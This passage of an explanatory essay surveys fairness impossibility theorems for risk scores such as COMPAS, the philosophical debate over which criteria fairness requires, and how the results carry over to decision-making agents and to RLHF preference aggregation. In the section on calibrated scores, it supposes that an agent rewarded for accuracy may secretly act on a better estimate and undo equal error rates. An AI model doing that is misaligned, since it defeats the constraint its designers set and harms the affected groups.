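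A smaller tolerance is enough when the tool is more precise. With a PPV of about 80% and the same FNR, a little over 3 points would be enough. This agrees with Bell and colleagues, who found that solutions become more common as PPV rises and concluded that improving a model can make it easier to treat groups fairly.

Even with a tolerance of 6 points, Black defendants who will not reoffend are still more likely to be flagged than white defendants who will not. This means about 21 more false alarms per 1,000 Black defendants than if their FPR were 29%. Whether 21 is acceptable is for the court to decide, but choosing a 6-point tolerance settles that in advance. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether any real predictor can reach these rates, which depends on how informative the records are.

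### What the five datasets show

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in real data from Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American census survey. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people. In one, the outcome was failing a mathematics exam and the groups were people living in towns and people living in the countryside.

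For each combination, an optimisation program tried to select a given share of the people so that the ratios between groups' FPRs, FNRs and PPVs all fell between 0.8 and 1.2. Bell and colleagues used ratios rather than percentage-point differences because FPRs of 0.2% and 4% are less than 5 points apart even though one is 20 times the other. To imitate an imperfect tool, they also required at least 30% of the selected people to be false positives.

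In 15 of the 32 cases, the program found a solution at every selection size, and in another 14 it found one at some sizes. It found none in the remaining three:

| Outcome | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian language exam | Female, male | 4%, 11% |
| German exam | Urban, rural | 9%, 27% |
| Loan default | Three levels of education | 11%, 22%, 25% |

The language exam had no solutions even though its gap was only 6 points. Travel time by race had a gap of 21 points, but its base rates were between 49% and 69%, and it had solutions when up to 55% of people were selected. When Bell and colleagues allowed a PPV of up to 85%, the German exam gained solutions for selections of 5% to 10%, but the other two cases still had none.

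Dividing people into smaller groups can make the conflict worse. Bell and colleagues prove that splitting groups by race and sex together never reduces the largest base-rate gap. In the income data, it raised the gap from 20 to 30 percentage points, and the largest workable selection rate fell from 50% to 35%. In the public medical coverage data, however, the range of workable selection rates grew even though the gap also grew.

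The more serious of two reasons for caution about these results is that the program had access to everyone's outcome when it chose whom to select. It could therefore pick exactly the right number of true and false positives from each group, which no court or lender can do. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable selection exists, then so does a model that makes it, since a function could look up each person's position in the dataset. But such a function can't assess anyone new. The experiment therefore shows that the criteria are compatible in these populations, but not that a model could learn to satisfy them from the records. Bell and colleagues name finding such a model as the next step.

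The other problem is that the ratio test on FNR is weak when the tool selects few people. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men have the condition, yet the program found solutions when the tool selected 5% to 10% of people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FPR of 4% for both sexes, so it selects about 5% of everyone. By Chouldechova's formula, it finds about 11% of the men who are ill and 1% of the women who are ill. The FNRs are 89% and 99%, so their ratio is well within the limits, although an ill man is 11 times as likely to be found as an ill woman. Bell and colleagues recommend small selections to make fair models more attainable, because a calibrated tool's PPV rises when it selects only the highest scores. Some of that advantage may come from how easily small selections pass the FNR ratio test.

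Later work has sometimes repeated the optimistic conclusion without these limits. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Bell and colleagues as evidence that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs, and gives the number of datasets as 18 instead of five.

### Keeping calibration and one balanced error rate

A designer could also drop one criterion entirely instead of loosening every criterion slightly. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied the case where a score must stay calibrated but only one of the two balance conditions has to hold. They start with the best calibrated score available for each group and make the better one worse until the groups' averages match on the chosen condition. To do this, the tool returns the group's base rate, rather than a score based on the person's record, for a random share α of the people in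 the better-served group.

Suppose that Black defendants who will not reoffend average 0.35 and white defendants who will not reoffend average 0.27. A white defendant whose record the tool ignores gets 0.39, the white base rate. The required share is

α = (0.35 − 0.27)/(0.39 − 0.27) = 2/3,

so the tool would have to ignore the records of two-thirds of white defendants. Calibration survives, because 39% of a random sample of white defendants reoffend. But the positives' averages, which were 0.66 for Black defendants and 0.58 for white defendants, become 0.66 and 0.45. Balancing one class has more than doubled the gap in the other.

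Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error, given the scores they started with. They are still unhappy with the method because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and decides at random whose record to use.

Sometimes even this is impossible. A calibrated score does worst when it gives everyone their group's base rate, so the average score for white defendants who will not reoffend cannot exceed 0.39. By the formula above, the average for Black defendants who will not reoffend is 0.51(1 − s), which exceeds 0.39 unless s is at least 0.24. For this reason, Pleiss and colleagues found no solution when they tried to equalise this average using COMPAS scores. On an income dataset, they could equalise the average scores of positives for men and women, but the gap for negatives grew. The adjustment did little harm only on a heart-disease dataset, because the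 weighted error they had chosen to equalise was already nearly equal.

A designer can also keep calibrated scores and require equal error rates only in the final decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies scores designed so that a decision-maker who treats both groups alike gets equal error rates. The decisions then lack predictive parity, so a decision is more informative about one group than about the other.

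### The price of predictive signal

Statistical parity and error-rate balance are much easier to reconcile approximately. Matsui Smola and Smola measure how informative a decision is by its signal, TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random flagging and 1 for perfect prediction. They prove that in each group

signal ≤ (ε + ρ)/|p₁ − p₂|,

where ε is now the gap between the shares of each group that the tool flags, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. With a base-rate gap of 12 points, a signal of 0.4 requires ε + ρ to be at least 4.8 points. A tool that catches 65% of positives and wrongly flags 25% of negatives in both groups meets this limit exactly: its error rates are equal, and the shares it flags differ by 4.8 points. A designer with a tolerance of 5 points would see no conflict at all.

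If the tolerance is smaller, the designer can meet it by giving up signal in proportion. For example, flagging no one in a random half of the population, regardless of their records, halves both the signal and the gap in the shares flagged, while error rates stay equal across groups. Varying the fraction excluded traces a straight frontier between unfairness and signal, up to the most informative decision with equal error rates. Past that point the frontier bends, and its shape depends on the data.

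Matsui Smola and Smola compute the frontier with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. The program chooses a randomised threshold for each group to maximise signal for a given limit on ε + ρ. They ran it on COMPAS and two income datasets, with base-rate gaps of 13, 20 and 9 points. A signal of 0.4 therefore requires at least 5.3, 8.0 and 3.4 points of unfairness respectively. The linear program came close to the frontier. Three methods that re-encode people's records to hide group membership mostly fell well short of it, so they gave up more signal than the base rates required. In all 30 runs, requiring exactly equal error rates did not reduce signal in the group that was harder to predict. Any further signal came from the other group, which had better records, but the tool could use those better records only by letting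 the error rates differ.

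## Are all the conflicting criteria really requirements of fairness?

The theorems rule out fair prediction only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. Many scholars assumed it does and concluded that bias is inevitable. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven criteria from the literature and argues that fairness requires at most one of them, calibration within groups.

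A single fair algorithm that violates a criterion proves that fairness doesn't require it. Such an example is easy to find for statistical parity. When base rates differ, a perfect predictor violates it by flagging different shares of the two groups, and few people would call the predictor unfair for that. The other criteria need a more careful example, because it is seldom obvious that a real algorithm is fair.

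### People, coins and rooms

Hedden imagines giving each person a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending each person at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm has better expected performance.

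Suppose room A ends up with 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, room B ends up with 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4, and the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates. Then 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
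| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| FPR divided by FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions per actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row is a criterion that the algorithm violates. Calibration is the only one of the eleven that holds, and it has to hold because the labels are true. Hedden's argument is then short:

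1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. The coin algorithm is fair.
3. The coin algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria.
4. Therefore fairness requires none of those ten.

If this is right, neither of the main theorems shows a conflict between requirements of fairness. Calibration would be the only requirement among the criteria in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, and none of the criteria in Chouldechova's theorem would be requirements. Neither the PPV that Northpointe cited to defend COMPAS nor the error rates that ProPublica cited against it would be a requirement.

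If 20 of the 40 people were randomly assigned to each room, the chance that room A would get everyone whose coin is labelled 0.75 or 0.125 is about 1 in 138 billion. Hedden needs only one possible case, so these odds don't refute the argument. But they do mean that a large gap between real groups needs some explanation other than luck, and Hedden accepts that such a gap can be evidence of unfairness.

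The example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not show that fairness requires it. Hedden separately defends calibration by arguing that without it, the same score is evidence of different risks in different groups. This argument supports only the condition that people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. Calibration also requires that rate to match the score, which is a matter of accuracy.

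Calibration alone can conflict with the requirement to ignore group membership, which many people think is part of fairness. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. An algorithm can then be calibrated only if it uses the room each coin is in. Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore group membership, but allows that this may be a true dilemma.

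### Why error rates depend on the mix of people

The coin algorithm makes fewer mistakes in room A because most of the coins there are easier to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same objection to error-rate criteria in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that fairness depends on how a tool treats people close to its threshold, whereas error rates also depend on how many people are far from it. This is the problem of infra-marginality.

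Suppose that in every group, 60% of people with a high-risk record reoffend and 20% of people with a low-risk record do. A tool flags everyone with a high-risk record.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk records | 50 | 20 |
| Low-risk records | 50 | 80 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 33% | 11% |
| FNR | 25% | 57% |

The tool treats any two people with the same record alike, yet the FPR is three times as high in group 1. If the police arrested another 100 low-risk people from group 1, that group's FPR would fall to 14%, even though nobody would be better off and the people arrested would be worse off.

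The philosopher Robert Long also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. As Raghavan summarises the argument, procedural fairness requires calibration, while gaps in error rates are irrelevant to it. Hedden's rooms suggest one reason to agree, which is that room A's false positive rate of 30% is not any individual's chance of a false positive. Anyone there who gets tails with a 0.75 coin was wrongly predicted heads, and anyone who gets tails with a 0.125 coin was correctly predicted tails. Moving either of them to room B would change which group's rate they count towards, but not their prediction.

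### Predicting people from other people's data

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin algorithm is fair but deny that this shows anything about the fairness of tools like COMPAS. A coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin and can be measured by tossing it many times. Nobody can measure a defendant's chance of reoffending through repeated trials, so a risk tool has to rely on what similar people did.

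Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. An insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own record, or from the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. In the second case, the driver pays for how others drive. They argue that this is wrong unless something justifies it, because it treats a person as a specimen of a group. The usual justification is a benefit to everyone, such as public safety. They suggest that this may not be enough, and that the harm done by mistakes may also have to be proportionate between groups. Equal error rates could make it proportionate.

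This argument allows that fairness may require an error-rate criterion but doesn't show that it does, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion fairness requires. The principle behind the argument is also disputed. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, to whom they are responding, argues that judging people on individual evidence also relies on generalisations.

Hedden's paper also contains a version of the argument that is harder to answer this way. If we randomly assign real people to two rooms and score them with any calibrated algorithm, including one that learned from other people's data, the error rates may differ between the rooms. But nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, so learning from other people's data is not enough to make an error-rate gap unfair.

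Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences what is in people's records. The disagreement is about where the resulting unfairness lies. Hedden places it in society, or in what officials do with the predictions, and not in the predictions themselves.

### Who bears the errors

Someone who would not have reoffended has done nothing to warrant being jailed as a risk. A court that relies on an imperfect tool will jail some people like this. Chouldechova's formula shows that if PPVs and FNRs are equal across groups, the court will jail a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, quoted by Raghavan, described the disadvantaged group as "paying the price for the uncertainty." On this view, the court owes the non-reoffenders it jails a justification, and it is hard to see why they should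 accept the score's average accuracy as one.

Another argument concerns incentives. Hardt and colleagues, whom Raghavan cites, argue that requiring similar error rates encourages organisations to collect data that predict well for every group. A lender whose scores only have to be calibrated can meet that requirement without improving its poor records on one group.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe, whereas fairness concerns what to do. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because a decision-maker who accepts many false alarms to avoid one miss in one group, but not in another, may care less about the first group. But the ratio can mislead, as it does with the coin algorithm, which uses the same threshold in both rooms yet makes 3 false positives and 1 false negative in room A and 4 of each in room B. Hellman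 treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, which is compatible with Hedden's conclusion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin algorithm passes this test because nobody could make it more accurate in room B. A risk tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group because nobody paid for better records would fail.

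### Doubts about calibration

Goel thinks calibration is generally desirable, but warned in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that it does little to guarantee equitable decisions. Suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment. In a group of 100 applicants, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 30% chance, so 60 will repay. If the lender ignores this group's records and gives them all a score of 0.6, the score is calibrated but nobody gets a loan. A check on error rates would reveal the problem, because the lender has refused every applicant who would have repaid.

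Others doubt that fairness requires calibration at all. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argues that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not others, so an example that supports either criterion doesn't generalise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and white people won't be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. An imperfect score therefore doesn't mean the same thing whatever group a person is in.

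Whether weakening calibration removes its conflict with error-rate balance depends on the weaker criterion chosen. Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, under which differences between groups' average scores must match the differences between their base rates. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024), Stewart, Eva and colleagues proved that this criterion still conflicts with error-rate balance. But in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), Nielsen and Stewart found another weakened form of calibration, which they call Spanning, that can hold together with error-rate balance in non-trivial cases. Whether Spanning keeps what mattered about calibration is a moral question that the proof doesn't settle.

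### Comparing matched people

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, tries to keep both sides' criteria by applying them only to matched people. Matching is a statistical method that pairs members of two groups who are alike in other respects. In the example with two kinds of record, one could keep 20 high-risk and 50 low-risk people from each group. Both groups would then have a PPV of 60%, an FPR of 17% and an FNR of 45%. Matching has equalised the base rates, and equal base rates are one of the exceptions in the theorems.

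Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, drew 1,000 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. Each pair had one Black and one white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge.

| Gap between Black and white defendants | All 8,732 records | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 22 points | 8 points |
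| FNR | 20 points | 6 points |
| PPV | 5 points | 3 points |

Most of the gap in error rates disappeared, but COMPAS still wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants with the same history. Half of the matched sample had no prior convictions, compared with 29% of the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce its own biases and misses relevant variables that nobody recorded.

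Matching can show whether a tool treats similar people differently, which is a narrower question than the one ProPublica asked. It doesn't change the error rates in the original groups. In the invented example, 33% of non-reoffenders in group 1 still get a false alarm, compared with 11% in group 2. Matching on prior convictions also treats the two groups' records as comparable, even if the police watched one group more closely.

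### What a proved conflict could mean

Hedden and Long think that one of the conflicting criteria was never a requirement of fairness. A designer who agrees can drop it without being unfair, but needs an argument like theirs to know which one to drop. The designer can't get that argument from the theorem, which counts equally against error-rate balance and calibration. Dropping a criterion may also shift the complaint from the predictions to the decisions based on them. Even if COMPAS's predictions were fair, a defendant whom a judge wrongly jailed because of them could still object to the jailing.

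A criterion might instead matter without being a strict requirement, and designers would then have to weigh it against others. Hedden replies that the coin algorithm is perfectly fair, so violating the ten criteria can't make it even slightly unfair. But Viganò and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, point out that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all. An error-rate gap may not matter in a game with coins but matter a great deal when an error means jail.

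Weighing suits criteria that come in degrees. Elzayn and Goldin, for example, measure how far a score is from calibration, not just whether it is calibrated. Weighing also requires someone to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another, such as how large a gap in PPVs to accept for a smaller gap in FPRs.

The worst possibility is that both norms are fully binding, so every available choice violates at least one of them. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give a legal example, the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven held a promotion exam for firefighters, and no Black firefighter would have been promoted based on the results. The city ignored the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Nineteen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

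The Court sided with the firefighters who had passed. It did not accept that the city would have been liable for disparate impact, so legally only one of the two norms had been breached. Patty and Penn nevertheless see a real conflict, since the city could not have minimised both kinds of disparity. Either those who had passed would lose their promotions or the department would promote no Black firefighters, and deciding which side had a legal claim did not remove the other side's loss.

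### Does "ought" imply "can"?

According to a common principle in ethics, nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. If no tool can satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance, nobody has a duty to build one that does. We would need a further premise to conclude that one of the two criteria is therefore not a requirement of fairness.

Suppose someone has promised to visit two friends in different cities at the same hour. They can keep either promise, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" cancels neither. Showing that one promise no longer binds would require a further assumption, that two separate duties always combine into a duty to do both, which people who believe in true moral conflicts reject. If the norms are only considerations to weigh, the principle applies only to the final verdict, and the losing consideration still had some weight.

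What people can do also changes over time. Otto Sahlgren is cautiously optimistic about the feasibility of fairness in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, and Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) respond to him in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*. They say the conflict arises when prediction is imperfect and base rates are unequal. A court can't change either condition within days, but a county might pay for better records within a year, and a government might narrow the difference in base rates over a generation. So if nobody can meet an obligation today, they may instead have an obligation to make it easier to meet later.

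The way the prediction is used can also change. Raghavan describes proposals to offer support to people a tool rates as high-risk instead of punishing them. The theorem would still hold and the errors would still fall unequally, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary offer of help, which is much easier to justify than an unnecessary night in jail.

### What a designer may infer

If a proof shows that no tool can meet a specification, the designer has to change the specification or the circumstances it assumes, but the proof doesn't determine which change to make. The designer could drop a criterion, widen a tolerance, turn a constraint into a weighted term in the reward, or rank the criteria by importance. Any of these might make the specification satisfiable, but they affect people differently, and choosing between them requires a moral argument.

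Even if Hedden's argument succeeds, it does not justify dropping every criterion except calibration from a specification. The argument is about the fairness of predictions, but a specification often governs decisions too. Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm if using it harms a disadvantaged group.

Where possible, Hedden would deal with the harm outside the score. Similarly, a city might charge drivers for using busy roads and cut poorer people's taxes to compensate, instead of designing a more complicated charge to protect them. But a company that sells risk scores to courts can't rewrite the bail laws. If nobody else will protect the people harmed by the score's errors, the company may have to build that protection in.

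## Do the theorems apply to an agent that acts, and not only to a predictor?

The theorems apply to any agent whose decisions about people meet the theorems' premises. But an agent can break those premises in more ways than a predictor can, since it may change how people behave, look for more evidence or hand a case to someone else.

### From predictor to policy

Take the simplest agent, which makes one decision about each person. It sees a record x and flags the person with probability π(x), and this function is its policy. Averaging π(x) over a group's positives gives the TPR, and averaging it over the negatives gives the FPR. Counting the flagged positives and negatives as before leads to Chouldechova's formula. Rearranged, it gives the odds that a flagged person in a group with base rate p is a positive:

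PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) · TPR/FPR.

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their PPVs can be equal only if their base rates are equal. For example, if the base rates are 51% and 39%, a policy with a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 25% in both groups has PPVs of 73% and 62%.

The reward does not appear in the formula, which holds for every policy that training could return. A designer can add a bonus for equal PPVs, penalise unequal FPRs, train for longer or switch to another learning algorithm, and each of these may change which policy training returns. But if no policy meets the constraints, none of these changes can produce one that does.

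The argument also covers agents with more than two actions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* proves a general version for any single output, which could be a score, a flag or a choice from a longer list. Suppose a court's agent can release, supervise or detain each defendant, and treats reoffenders alike in both groups and non-reoffenders alike in both groups:

| Action | Share of reoffenders | Share of non-reoffenders | Reoffenders among those who get it, base rate 51% | Reoffenders among those who get it, base rate 39% |
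|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20% | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Supervise | 30% | 30% | 51% | 39% |
| Detain | 50% | 20% | 72% | 62% |

For each action, the people who receive it have different odds of reoffending in the two groups. Those odds equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of reoffenders who receive the action divided by the share of non-reoffenders who receive it. The ratio is the same in both groups, but the base-rate odds differ.

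In a longer sequence of actions, the formula still holds for each such decision among the people who reach it. Constraints on totals over the whole sequence need a different check, which a later section describes.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

- The groups have different base rates.
- The agent's information is imperfect. For predictive parity and error-rate balance, this means that it wrongly flags at least some people.
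- The conflicting constraints apply to the same decisions.
- The agent has to be at least minimally useful.

An agent that flags nobody violates neither error-rate balance nor predictive parity, because it has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100% in every group and no PPV to compare. A designer who wants to rule this out has to add a minimum, such as a TPR of at least 50%.

Uselessness is no way out for a calibrated score, since its average in each group must still equal that group's base rate.

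### When the agent changes the base rates

The original theorems treat people's behaviour as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let it respond to the agent. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting their income honestly. Complying has a cost c, which varies from person to person and is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. The agent then sees noisy evidence of what the person did and either grants or withholds a favourable decision worth r. People who comply get this decision with probability TPR and people who don't get it with probability FPR, so a person complies if

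c ≤ r · (TPR − FPR).

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are that low, so it depends on the agent's error rates and the reward attached to its decisions.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without any incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. Suppose the agent has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups. If a favourable decision is worth nothing to people in X and 2.5 to people in Y, everyone in Y with a cost of up to 2.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1 will comply. This raises Y's base rate to 50%, the same as X's. The PPV is then 70% in both groups, so predictive parity and error-rate balance hold together.

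Penn and Patty prove that a design like this always exists, and that it never has to discourage either group from complying. But it may require the same decision to have different consequences for different groups. In this example the consequences must differ, because costs are one unit higher in Y, so any common reward would leave Y complying less.

Giving everyone the same reward can equalise the base rates if the two cost distributions cross. For example, if the standard deviation in X is 2 instead of 1, a reward of 5 brings compliance to 84% in both groups. But if the mean in Y is −1, the distributions cross only at a cost of −2. Equalising the base rates with a common reward would then mean penalising compliance until it fell from 50% in X and 84% in Y to 16% in both.

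None of this contradicts the theorems, since the design works by making base rates equal, which is one of their exceptions. It also works only if people change what they do. If they merely learn to make their records look better, the base rates don't change and the conflict remains. The model also doesn't fit past convictions or medical diagnoses, which nobody can change in response to a rule.

An agent can also create a new conflict. Suppose costs have a mean of 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in X and 2 in Y. Without a reward, half of each group complies. By the same formula, a common reward of 5 raises compliance to 98% in X but only 84% in Y. A designer who checked the specification against pre-deployment data would have seen equal base rates and concluded there was no conflict.

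### Looking for more evidence

An agent may be able to order a test, ask a question or search a database before it decides. Better information shrinks the imbalance in a calibrated score, but only perfect information removes it.

For yes-or-no decisions, it is enough to eliminate false positives, as the blood test did. An agent at a benefits office might do so by accusing people of fraud only after finding a forged document. It would then only have to miss the same share of fraudsters in each group.

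But choosing whom to investigate is also a decision about people. If investigations find fraud at the same rate in both groups and miss the same share of fraudsters in each, innocent people in the group where fraud is more common are more likely to be investigated. The agent could avoid this by investigating everyone, if the office can afford it.

### Handing cases to a person

Some classifiers can pass a case to a human instead of deciding it. As Raghavan explains, such a classifier can in theory satisfy any combination of criteria on the cases it keeps, as long as it chooses them so that base rates are equal across groups.

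The two invented groups from the first section show how this works. Each had 100 defendants, of whom 50 would reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. Suppose the agent can recognise 60 people in the second group who will not reoffend, and passes them to a judge. It keeps 100 people from the first group and 40 from the second, and half of each will reoffend. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, its results are:

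| | First group | Second group, cases kept | Second group, if the judge releases all 60 | Second group, if the judge detains 12 of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 75% | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The agent meets all three criteria on its own cases, but the court as a whole does not. If the judge releases everyone whose case the agent handed over, the false positive rates are unequal. The judge could equalise them only by wrongly detaining 12 people, which would make the positive predictive values unequal instead. Raghavan points out that the original theorems still apply to the whole decision process, including the human.

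So a designer who constrains only the agent may get a satisfiable specification while defendants face the same disparities as before. In this example, all the deferred cases also come from one group, which could itself draw complaints.

### A calibrated score behind a balanced decision

An agent often forms an estimate and then acts on it, so a designer can require the estimate to be calibrated and the action to have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar) takes this approach.

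They prove that a decision can come from some calibrated score, with the same cut-off t for everyone, exactly when two conditions hold in every group:

- Among people it flags, the share of positives is at least t.
- Among people it does not flag, the share of positives is below t.

Both conditions are necessary because, as in the loan example, a calibrated score's average on each side of the cut-off equals the share of positives there. They are also sufficient, because the designer can give each flagged person a score equal to the share of positives among flagged people in their group, and give each unflagged person the corresponding share among unflagged people in their group.

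Consider again the policy with a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 25% in both groups, and base rates of 51% and 39%. The scores would be:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Not flagged | 0.33 | 0.23 |

These scores are calibrated, and any cut-off from 0.34 to 0.62 gives the two groups equal error rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds for the scores, since positives and negatives both average about 10 points higher in the first group. Calibration and equal error rates are compatible here only because calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the decisions made from them.

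At a cut-off of 0.7, this solution no longer works, because nobody in the second group would be flagged. Whether another solution exists depends on how informative the records are. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative records never shrink the set of possible solutions. But the set can shrink to only policies that flag everyone or nobody if the decision-maker thinks one kind of error is far worse than the other.

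They applied the method to COMPAS and removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used an American survey with more than 1,800 variables to simulate a lender, requiring only equal true positive rates for people with more and less education. If scores had been chosen purely for accuracy, 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less would have received loans. With the method, 73% of creditworthy applicants in both groups received loans, and the lender's loss rose by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive variables, a common alternative, lowered the two figures to 60% and 52% and raised the loss by 14%.

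Raghavan notes that this approach requires a human decision-maker to apply the cut-off and do nothing else, which may be unacceptable in practice. An agent can follow a cut-off reliably, but it may also have access to the more accurate estimate that the designer used to build the fair score. If the agent is rewarded for accuracy, it has an incentive to act on that estimate, which would bring back the unequal error rates.

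### Can one utility function rank every outcome?

Some authors draw much broader conclusions from other impossibility theorems. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) uses results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, to argue that a powerful AI should not have a utility function. A utility function ranks all outcomes from best to worst by giving each one a number.

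A well-known paradox of this kind compares three populations:

| Population | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| B | 1 million, plus 1 billion more | 101 for the first million, 1 for the rest |
| C | 1.001 billion | 2 |

B seems better than A, because the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. C seems better than B, because its total welfare is higher and equally shared. But many people think A is better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. No ranking can include all three judgements.

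One response is to make the agent unsure which ranking is right. Eckersley shows that the theorems then become lower bounds on the agent's uncertainty. Every ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong, so an agent that spreads its belief over several rankings must give at least one comparison a probability of 2/3 or less. For a cycle of n comparisons, it must give at least one a probability of 1 − 1/n or less.

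The argument assumes that the agent must rank every possible population and that all the ethical judgements are binding. Many agents never need such a ranking. An agent that decides who gets bail does not have to choose between A, B and C, so a conflict that arises only in that choice doesn't make its specification unsatisfiable. The problem is much harder to dismiss for an agent that influences how many people will ever live.

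### Learning from people who disagree

Chatbot developers often base the reward on people's judgments instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained using that model's scores. When annotators disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, much as an election combines votes.

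Suppose three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that agreed with the majority on every pair would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible however long the model is trained.

Arrow's theorem, the most famous result in the theory of voting, shows that the problem is not peculiar to majority rule. It covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking, whatever those rankings are. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

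- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B.
- No one person always decides.

Arrow's theorem requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, so there may be no conflict if the annotators mostly agree. The rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, describes a theorem in which preferences do have strengths and the agent maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, but someone has to choose the weights. Eckersley also allows that Arrow's conditions may not apply to AI.

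A chatbot also doesn't need a complete ranking. In the example with three annotators, it could give each response a third of the time. On average, no more than half of the annotators would then prefer any single response to the chatbot's. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a chatbot directly on the comparisons instead of on a score, works this way. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

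Some failures of RLHF come from the training method and not from any impossibility. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, ranks responses by how often they would win against a randomly chosen alternative, given unlimited data and a free choice of scores. A wins 60% of the time against either alternative. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 70%, so B comes first, although A would come first if C were removed.

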